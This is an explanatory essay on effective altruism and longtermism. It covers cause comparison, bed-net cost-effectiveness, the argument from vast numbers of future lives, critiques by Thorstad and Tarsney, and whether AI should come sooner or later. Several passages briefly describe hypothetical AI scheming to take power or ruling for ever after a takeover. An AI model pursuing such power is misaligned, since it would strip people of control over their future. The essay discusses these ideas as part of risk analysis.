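# Effective altruism, longtermism and the pace of AI development

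## What are effective altruism and longtermism, and how did AI become central to them?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Longtermism, which developed largely within EA, is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Both have shaped how people who build, fund and criticise advanced artificial intelligence think about its dangers. Some adherents have helped start AI companies, while others, often reasoning from the same premises, have campaigned to pause those companies' work.

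The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism, including the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, chose it by vote. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes two projects, which are working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then acting on the answer. His definition includes no duty to make sacrifices, and 80 per cent of the movement's leaders had said in a 2015 survey that they wanted it left out. At least as a first approximation, "good" here means well-being, with everyone's counting equally. But MacAskill's formal statement of that equality covers only comparisons between worlds that contain exactly the same people. He leaves open the important question of whether it is good to add more happy people to the world.

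### Choosing a cause

Effective altruists tend to compare whole problems before they compare charities. They ask how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how little effort already goes into it (neglectedness), and how far extra effort would get (tractability, or solvability). The careers-advice group behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats the tests as terms in a multiplication:

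good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle quantities cancel when the terms are multiplied, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. The last term, neglectedness, is higher for small budgets because an extra dollar increases them by a much larger percentage. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming.

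Mosquito nets are the standard example from global health. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell explains its largest grant to date, $276 million with a co-funder for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The problem is large. About 8.4 per cent of children there die before the age of five, and malaria contributes to some 56 per cent of those deaths. It is also neglected. The Global Fund, historically the main funder of the country's net campaigns, caps the share of its malaria money that any one country can receive, and without the grant roughly 16 of 26 provinces would have had no mass campaign between 2027 and 2029. The problem is tractable because nets work and each additional one costs about $6 to buy and deliver. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths. Dividing the grant by that number gives about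 $4,100 per death averted, a little better than the $5,500 per life saved that GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists for the nets it funded in 2022 to 2024. Even for nets, cost-effectiveness is quite uncertain, with the middle half of GiveWell's projections for the grant spanning nearly a factor of four.

Bed nets reduce malaria gradually, whereas a new vaccine might end most of it or achieve nothing. Effective altruists compare the two by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. 80,000 Hours therefore scores a 10 per cent chance of solving an entire problem the same as a certain 10 per cent reduction in it, though it concedes that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally. This method allows a research programme with no track record to compete with bed nets if its potential benefit is large enough.

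### From famine relief to the far future

Effective altruism's moral starting point is older than the movement. By late 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) asked what people in rich countries owed them. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. One ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial next to a death. Singer drew from this the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Under this principle, the duty is the same however far away the person is, and even if other people could help but don't. A stranger ten thousand miles away therefore has the same claim as a neighbour's child, and giving to famine relief is a duty rather than optional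 generosity.

Singer focused mostly on how much people should give, while the organisations that became the core of EA concentrated on where they should give it. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to scrutinise charities with the methods they had used on investments. In 2009 MacAskill, his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the physician Bernadette Young started Giving What We Can, a society that asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income. It began with 23 members.

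If a person's distance from us in miles makes no moral difference, perhaps distance in years makes none either. But the refugees in Bengal existed whether or not anyone helped them, while many people of the far future will exist only if things go a certain way. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist, so human extinction would be a loss of every good life that might have followed. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in this debate usually means people alive today. Extinction is still a catastrophe on that view, but because about eight billion people would die, not because their descendants would never exist.

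MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, and it caught on among like-minded philosophers and effective altruists (Steele 2022, *Longtermism*). He first defined it as the view that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the very long-run future. He later used the word for the milder view that the long-run future is *a* key priority, partly because he expected the stronger version to meet resistance. The stronger version is now called "strong longtermism", and it holds that the long-run future matters most in the most important decisions. A strong longtermist can compare options first by their effects a thousand or more years from now, and consider nearer effects only to choose among the best of those options.

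### How AI moved up the list

Worry about AI had a separate history. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, more than a decade before anyone called themselves an effective altruist, and its early work was on how to design a "friendly" AI. The idea of existential risk joined the two histories. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable global dictatorship. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, did much to develop the idea.

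In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at a conference on effective altruism, Bostrom (2014) gave the reasoning for focusing on existential risk. Nobody can calculate the effects of an action over billions of years. Similarly, a chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it scores positions on rough features such as material and the safety of the king. For people trying to do good on the largest scale, Bostrom proposed "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an OK outcome. In practice, this means reducing existential risk. He offered it as a rule of thumb that gives the wrong answer in some cases.

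Bostrom ranked superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, high among the events that might decide the outcome. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches human ability across those tasks.) His book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, focused on an AI that schemes to take power so it can pursue its own objective.

Within two years the cause rankings reflected this. In 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours judged risks from AI over a thousand times more promising to work on than health in the developing world, which ranked lowest of its ten areas. This ratio depends heavily on what one counts. 80,000 Hours measures scale mainly by significance for future generations, and invites people with other values to substitute their own measure. Its scoring table equates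 a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction with saving a billion years of healthy life every year, though the group calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain.

Effective altruism's focus on AI may seem odd for a movement so attached to evidence, since there are no trials to consult. MacAskill thinks it seems odd because people have too narrow an idea of evidence. No randomised trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, so one has to use theory, models and whatever data there are. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means that estimates for AI are of a different kind from estimates for malaria nets, which can draw on trials.

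The best-known estimates of existential risk come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). His best guesses for the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years, as he restated them in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, were 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values), 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Ord made these estimates before covid and well before ChatGPT. For AI, he started from what he took to be the overall expert view, that there was about an even chance of AI systems outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive.

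Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) found even that margin suspiciously narrow for such a subject, and said it was unclear whether the AI figure covered only systems that turn on their makers or also obedient systems used by a tyrant. Both complaints seem fair. Ord told sceptics in the book that the exact figure matters less than one might think, since a risk of 1 in 100 would also be a global priority.

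By 2024 Ord thought that none of the figures had changed much. Language models were not inherently agents with goals, which made the older scenario less plausible, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion in capability.

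MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* brought longtermism to general readers in August 2022. The book received heavy press coverage and, as Steele notes, an endorsement from Elon Musk.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Readers who meet all this at once can easily take it for a single position. It contains at least three claims:

- The long-run future matters a great deal.
- Advanced AI threatens it.
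- AI should therefore come later than it otherwise would.

The conclusion that AI should come later does not follow from the other two. Even if the risk from AI is high, delay makes sense only if the risk would be lower at the later date, by enough to justify the wait. Someone who thinks superintelligence would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe whether it arrived in 2035 or 2045 does not yet have a reason to prefer 2045, even if they are terrified of AI and care only about the far future.

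In 2014 Bostrom mildly favoured delay. He wanted AI "probably to happen a little bit slower" than it otherwise would, mainly to leave more time for preparation, and he wanted faster progress on methods for controlling it. This applied his principle of differential technological development, which is to delay dangerous technologies and hasten those that protect against them. He also described circumstances in which he would reverse this advice, even though the future would still be important and AI still dangerous. If some other technology, such as nanotechnology, were about to wipe us out, one might want to "try the AI wildcard as soon as possible". A superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so it would be better to face AI first.

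Beliefs about who will build the technology can have the same effect. In the talk, Bostrom gives a series of arguments about funding nanotechnology, each reversing the one before, and says the same pattern could apply to other technologies. If someone will develop a dangerous technology anyway, it may be better for responsible people to develop it first. But if responsible people are already ahead, more funding only shortens the time to prepare. Then again, perhaps nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way. The disagreement at each step is about how people and institutions behave, which concern for future generations can't resolve.

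People can also fear AI without being longtermists or effective altruists. A one-in-a-hundred chance that AI kills everyone now alive equals about 80 million deaths in expected value, even without counting future people. Ord recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, voiced deep concern in May 2023 about what they had created. Soon afterwards, The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and heads of international bodies, called the pace of AI progress an existential threat without proper global regulation.

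Many effective altruists are not longtermists, and much of the movement's money still goes to poor people alive today. Coefficient Giving, the EA-affiliated funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives to work on AI risk but also put $212 million into the Congolese nets. In 2026 it raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly double what it had directed to them over the previous decade. It describes the increase as a one-off surge.

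## How does the argument from future generations work?

The standard academic case for putting the far future first comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Hilary Greaves, like MacAskill, is an Oxford philosopher. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Future people count equally. A person's well-being matters as much in the year 3000 as it does today.
2. There could be vastly many of them.
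3. Some things people can do now predictably change whether those future people will exist, or how well they will live.
4. We should give great weight to expected value, so a small chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a modest benefit that is certain.

If all four are true, someone with a large sum to give away does the most good by choosing whatever is best for the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill take to start about a hundred years from now. They think bed nets do a lot of good, but that the best far-future options do many times more.

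The argument needs more than the claim that future people matter equally, since someone could accept that and still see nothing wrong with there being no future people. For this reason the philosopher Nick Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, argues separately that it is important that people exist in the future and that we should not discount benefits to them. Greaves and MacAskill start from the total view but later argue that their case does not depend on it.

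### How many people could there be?

Greaves and MacAskill take their population figures from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). For each scenario, Newberry multiplies the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of lives it could support per century.

For an Earth-bound future, he assumes a lifespan of a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which is conservative for a mammal species. The United Nations expects the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. That makes roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) lives, about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived.

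Space settlement raises the estimates of both population and how long humanity lasts. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from it, so Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion. He assumes humanity lasts about 2.5 billion years, halfway to the end of the Sun's main lifetime. For the Milky Way and the galaxies beyond it, he counts stars and assumes civilisation lasts for trillions of years.

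Counting digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers) raises the totals again. Newberry assumes that 1 per cent of the available sunlight powers them and that each needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

| Where people live | Biological lives | If minds can be digital |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

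The largest of these figures is 10⁴⁰ times the smallest, so they support little beyond the claim that the number of future lives could be vast. At least one also contains an error. Newberry describes multiplying the Solar System's capacity, about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century, by the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars. This gives about 10³⁰ lives per century, but he prints 10²⁵, and Greaves and MacAskill reprint it. Correcting the figure would multiply the biological total for the Milky Way by about 100,000 but change neither paper's conclusion.

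In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly arrives at totals of 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. *Nick Bostrom: how big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from the book on the forum LessWrong, shows how he calculates them. For biological lives, he supposes that a tenth of the stars within reach have a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. For digital lives, he divides the total computation that all the reachable stars could power by the amount needed to simulate a human brain for a century. One reader of the extract objects that counting digital beings in human lives is premature, because they might be nearly immortal, easy to copy and capable of far more intense feelings than ours. Newberry assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will still be a meaningful unit.

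None of these scenarios is a forecast. The largest scenario dominates the expected number of future lives even if it is unlikely. Suppose the most likely future holds 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50 per cent chance of immediate extinction only halves the expected number, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. They also do the calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the Earth-only figure, because they don't want the case to depend on remote chances of settling the galaxy.

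The Doomsday Argument raises a different doubt, about how many people are still to come. If the future population were enormous, we would be among the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. That would be surprising, so perhaps the total will be much smaller. Newberry replies that philosophers still dispute this reasoning, and that other evidence about our prospects can outweigh it. He adds that the argument, taken at face value, implies an infinite expected number of people, because the probability it gives to larger and larger populations shrinks too slowly for the average to be finite.

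### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of what such numbers do in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It needs neither spaceships nor digital minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people at a time live on it for about a century each, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose some action cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Then:

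10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The action saves 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action that saves a million people for certain. Greaves and MacAskill note that with only 10¹⁴ future lives, it would still save a million in expectation.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians treating this claim as a literal guide to policy. His unease carries some weight because he worries a great deal about extinction. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that someone has already achieved the reduction in risk. Nobody could measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the chance of extinction, and a policy meant to lower the risk by that much might instead raise it by as much.

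### What can anyone do about it?

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most actions probably fade, or become impossible to predict, long before a century is up. But they claim that some actions are exceptions, because the world can settle into states that last. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball that rolls about on a windy green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole. Survival is a shallower one, since a species that has lasted this long tends to go on lasting. An action that changes the odds of the world settling into one of these states therefore changes the far future in a predictable direction.

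A superintelligent AI might rule for as long as civilisation lasted, whether it took over the world itself or was handed power by a dictator who had used it to crush all opposition. Software can copy itself, so such a ruler need never die. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that values, institutions or the division of resources might also become fixed this century.

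Greaves and MacAskill then compare prices. They take bed nets as roughly the best that money can do in the near term, at about $4,000 per life, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their estimates for three longer-term projects, in lives saved (or the equivalent) per $100, depend on how many future people one expects:

| Project | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
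| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three projects beat bed nets if there are 10²⁴ or 10¹⁸ future lives, but only the AI project does if there are 10¹⁴. So a reader who sets aside space settlement and digital minds has to rely on the AI estimate, which has the least evidence behind it.

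That estimate is the product of two judgements. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and they suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of one in 100,000. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates. No survey supports the 1 per cent figure, though the 0.1 per cent is well below the 5 per cent median in a survey of AI researchers.

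 The share that $1 billion would prevent has no survey behind it at all.

Even for asteroids, the estimated cost per life saved depends heavily on the assumptions. Greaves and colleagues, using the same 10¹⁴ future lives, cite a $20 billion deflection system that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century, at $400 per life saved. The asteroid search in the table costs about $3 million per life saved. The projects differ, but most of the gap comes from very different assumptions about how likely an asteroid is to cause extinction.

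### From what is best to what we ought to do

The argument so far is about which options are best. Greaves and MacAskill call its conclusion axiological strong longtermism (axiology is the study of value). Deontic strong longtermism is the further claim that people *ought* to choose those options. Someone could agree that AI safety research does more good than anything else and still deny that anyone has a duty to fund it.

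Greaves and MacAskill connect the two claims by arguing that one ought to choose something close to the best option when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral prohibition applies. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on Singer's pond. You may refuse to wade in for a child's football, even if her joy would outweigh your ruined clothes, but you must wade in if she is drowning. They think that choosing where to give is more like the drowning case, since the stakes are enormous and giving to one cause costs the donor no more than giving to another. The principle doesn't permit atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill deny that good long-run effects could have justified the guillotine, partly because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

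In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen rejects the idea that high stakes override other moral considerations. He also appeals to the non-identity problem. Any policy big enough to shape the far future will also change who is born, so the people in a bad future can't complain that a different policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they would not have existed. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same is true of climate policy. Most of the expected damage from climate change falls on people not yet born, and climate policy will change who those people are, but governments plainly ought to act anyway.

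Greaves and MacAskill's reply to another objection is weaker. Some philosophers think that tiny benefits to each of a huge number of people can't add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. On that view, a minute improvement in each future person's prospects might not justify letting a child die of malaria now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, yet was surely required to fight. But they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper on strong longtermism, argues that they haven't shown that such views are mistaken. That seems right, since the choice between funding bed nets and trying to improve the far future is much closer to the case their examples leave out.

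### Where other moral views part company

Economists routinely count a benefit for less the later it comes, partly because people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Greaves and MacAskill accept this. But pure time discounting counts well-being itself for less merely because it comes later, so future people don't count equally. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps 1 ÷ 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ of its value, or about one part in 21,000. Saving 21,000 lives then would be worth about as much as saving one now. If the population and its well-being stayed constant for ever, everything after the first hundred years would count for only about as much as 37 years at the present level.

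Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate of this kind defeats their argument. They reply that the rate should be zero, as nearly all moral philosophers hold, along with 38 per cent of the economists in one survey of experts on discounting. Greaves and colleagues test this with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years' time and saving two people from torture in a hundred years' time. Surely you should save the two. Discounting at 1 per cent favours the one, because the extra ninety years cut the value of the later rescue by more than half. This is a strong reply, and it is hard to see how a discounter could justify giving the two people's pain less weight.

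People who hold person-affecting views can accept that everyone's well-being counts equally, whenever they live, but in Greaves and colleagues' phrase, they care about "making lives good but not about making good lives". On these views, the 10⁻⁸ cut in extinction risk in Bostrom's example saves 80 lives in expectation instead of 100 million, because it protects only the eight billion people now alive.

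Greaves and MacAskill reply by turning from extinction to AI takeover. In their scenarios, a huge population, perhaps made up largely of conscious AIs, exists whether or not AI takes over, and our actions change how well its members live. This reply works against some person-affecting views but not all. "Narrow" versions hold that two futures containing different people can't be compared, however happy or wretched those people are. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss these versions as implausible for that reason.

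*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) defines **the Asymmetry** as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no requirement to create good ones. On this view, the loss of happy descendants doesn't count against extinction. Extinction might even be the lesser evil, because a long future would almost certainly contain some miserable lives. Greaves and MacAskill reply that steering AI matters regardless, because it could affect how much misery a very long-lived civilisation contains. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry may well remain a longtermist, then, but would aim to prevent terrible futures rather than secure populous ones.

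**Special duties.** Many people think they owe more to their family, their compatriots or their own generation than to strangers in the distant future. They deny that they should give everyone's well-being equal weight in their own decisions, even if it matters equally from an impartial point of view. Greaves and MacAskill allow that one may always save one's own child, but they doubt that a reasonable preference for contemporaries could be large enough to matter. In their table, AI work is 4,000 times as effective as bed nets even with 10¹⁴ future lives, so a donor would have to give a living stranger more than 4,000 times the weight of a future one to prefer the nets. This reply depends on the AI estimate, and it does not answer someone who believes in a duty that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

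In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson proves results meant to show that anyone who rejects longtermism on moral grounds alone must give up other principles that are hard to abandon. He thinks it is more promising to dispute the empirical claims, such as how long humanity will last or what we can predictably change. Greaves and MacAskill see the weakest points of their own argument in similar places: the cost-effectiveness figures, the worry that we are clueless about distant effects, and the charge that it is fanatical to chase tiny probabilities of vast rewards.

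### Sooner or later?

Suppose the argument succeeds completely. It still doesn't tell anyone whether AI should arrive sooner or later. Leaving aside whatever is lost by reaching a good future late, the value of moving superintelligence from one date to another is:

(risk of catastrophe at the old date − risk at the new date) × value of the future

The four premises make the last term enormous, but they don't settle whether the difference in brackets is positive or negative. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill recommend safety research and cooperation between countries and companies, and their estimate of the value of this work contains no date. Their 2019 draft had a heading for "Speeding up progress" beside those on extinction, but the 2021 version has no such heading.

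In his 2014 talk, Bostrom illustrated how far this uncertainty extends by imagining a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list to save everyone a little time. If the main long-run effect is to bring AI slightly closer, he said, the secretary may well have made the world worse in expectation. He also found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth is good or bad for the long run. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion difference in risk between two dates amounts to 10¹⁵ expected lives, whichever date is safer.

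## Does the argument survive uncertainty about the far future?

To make their case, Greaves and MacAskill multiply a small reduction in risk by a very large number of future lives. Someone who accepts all their moral premises can still doubt both numbers. Humanity may not last long enough for those people to exist, and an action taken now may not help the far future, or may harm it.

### Why a more dangerous world lowers the stakes

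The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, for longtermists, reducing existential risk often matters less when the risk is high. He starts from a simple model of Ord's in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction.

Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

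v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

Ord puts the total existential risk for this century at one in six. If every century carried a 20 per cent risk, the whole future would be worth only four centuries like this one, whereas at 0.1 per cent it would be worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for whatever follows, which adds up to v ÷ r. So the gain is:

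(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival leads to only five centuries' worth of value. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds one percentage point, and survival leads to fifty centuries' worth. Both gains equal half a century's worth of value. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain no more than one century's value, v, however long humanity might in principle last.

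In other versions of the model, reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent. Thorstad also considers a version in which later centuries are better than this one, with the nth century worth n² times the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains nearly 50,000v if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20 per cent, where v is the value of this century. Thorstad allows that a high risk may be easier to reduce than a low one, which would make efforts to reduce a high risk more valuable.

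The model greatly reduces Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the value of AI safety spending. They assume that $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that saves lives at a dollar each, 4,000 times more cheaply than bed nets. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, surviving this one leads to about five centuries' worth of people, or 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, so the same spending saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is still half the $4,000 it costs to save a life with bed nets, but a factor of two means little when nobody has evidence for how much risk the money would remove.

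A smaller future weakens the longtermist arguments both for speeding up AI development and for delaying it, so uncertainty about the far future doesn't favour either side.

### The time of perils

Longtermists can avoid Thorstad's result if existential risk will soon fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, this risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad takes the phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering powerful technologies and either learning to limit them or dying out.

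Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future)

The left-hand term covers the perilous centuries and is always less than v. Nearly all the hope lies in the right-hand term, which is large only if the perils are short and the later risk is tiny. With a 20 per cent risk during the perils, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries:

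| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

(Thorstad writes 160 in the text for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table give 16.) He compares a person who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first person has good reason to sacrifice a lot to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

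Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall sharply as humanity's wisdom catches up with its power. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the familiar kinds of progress look too small to reduce the risk that much. For example, if all countries acted as one, each would care about everyone's survival instead of only its own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so unity could make survival at most twenty times as important to them. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would be unlikely to spare settlements on Mars. Some economists' growth models also produce a time of perils, because richer societies spend more on safety.

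There is also reason to expect risk to stay high or rise. Today's risk is high because we have invented dangerous technologies, and our descendants will presumably invent more.

The strongest argument for the hypothesis is about AI, and Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote as too large for the paper. An aligned superintelligence might detect engineered plagues, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, in which case the perils could end within decades. Suppose they end with this century, and the risk afterwards is one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent would then be worth 20,000 centuries. Even a one-in-ten chance that this scenario is true contributes 2,000 centuries to the expected value, so Thorstad's conclusion is much less secure than the algebra behind it.

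But a system able to suppress every future danger would need enormous power over everyone, for ever, and people could misuse that power or align the system to the wrong values. If several superintelligences competed instead, the perils might continue. I think we can say only that the AI version has a non-negligible probability, but that is enough to keep the far future important. It leaves the question of timing open, because it makes a botched transition to superintelligence far worse, which favours care, but also means that humanity stays exposed to every other danger until the transition happens.

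### Three corrections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that published estimates use cumulative risk instead of risk per period, omit "background risk" (here, every danger that a project leaves in place), and don't account for how populations grow and shrink.

Bostrom calculates that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save that share of 10¹⁶ lives. This holds only if the cut applies to cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time in the next billion years. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires the risk in each of ten million centuries to be no more than about two in a million. That is some 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists expect this century, and people alive today have little control over the risk half a billion years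 from now. A longtermist can answer that the calculation works if nearly all the danger lies in the present century, but that answer again depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

For the other dangers, Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its level, in a world that would otherwise hold ten billion people for a million years. But people whom the money saves from a plague may die in some other catastrophe, and the spending may not reduce the risk in later centuries at all. Under one of their three methods of estimating the biological risk, the cost per year of life saved changes as follows:

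| | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Counting the other dangers | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Also limiting the effect to this century | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

By numerical coincidence, counting the other dangers makes no difference at 1 per cent. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health work is about $100 per year of life, and both fully corrected estimates fall well short of that standard.

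Population makes the largest difference. MacAskill pictures humanity's future as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. Thorstad objects that this counts how many people the Earth could support, even though birth rates in most rich countries have been too low for decades to keep the population steady. If the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, demographers' projections imply only 20 to 30 billion future people, or two to three stick figures, which is about two million times fewer than MacAskill pictures.

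A commenter in the forum thread *There's a typo in the title of this post* complained that these are disputes about modelling assumptions and that Thorstad finds no mistake in the moral mathematics. That seems a fair objection to Thorstad's title, but it doesn't answer his criticism of the estimates. The better reply is that nobody should be sure of Thorstad's assumptions either. If his figure of 30 billion people has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the older figure of 10¹⁴ has a 1 per cent chance, the expected number is still about a trillion. Thorstad himself notes that digital minds might multiply far more readily than humans if someone programmed them to value expansion.

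### How quickly do the effects fade?

Christian Tarsney asks how long an action taken today keeps making a difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health work, which yields 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is reducing existential risk, which he deliberately assumes is hard. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by only 1 per cent. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

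A successful rescue may not matter for long. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Either event would cancel the difference the money made. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate, the chance that the difference still exists shrinks exponentially with time. Value in the distant future therefore counts for less, even though Tarsney gives everyone's well-being equal weight.

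The results depend mainly on that yearly rate and on whether people settle space:

- If humanity spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk beats public health when the rate is below about 0.0135 per cent a year, or a little over 1 per cent per century.
- If humanity stays on Earth, the rate has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving here may exceed that by itself.

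Thorstad slows settlement in the space model, so that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out another. The rate then has to be almost ten times lower than before.

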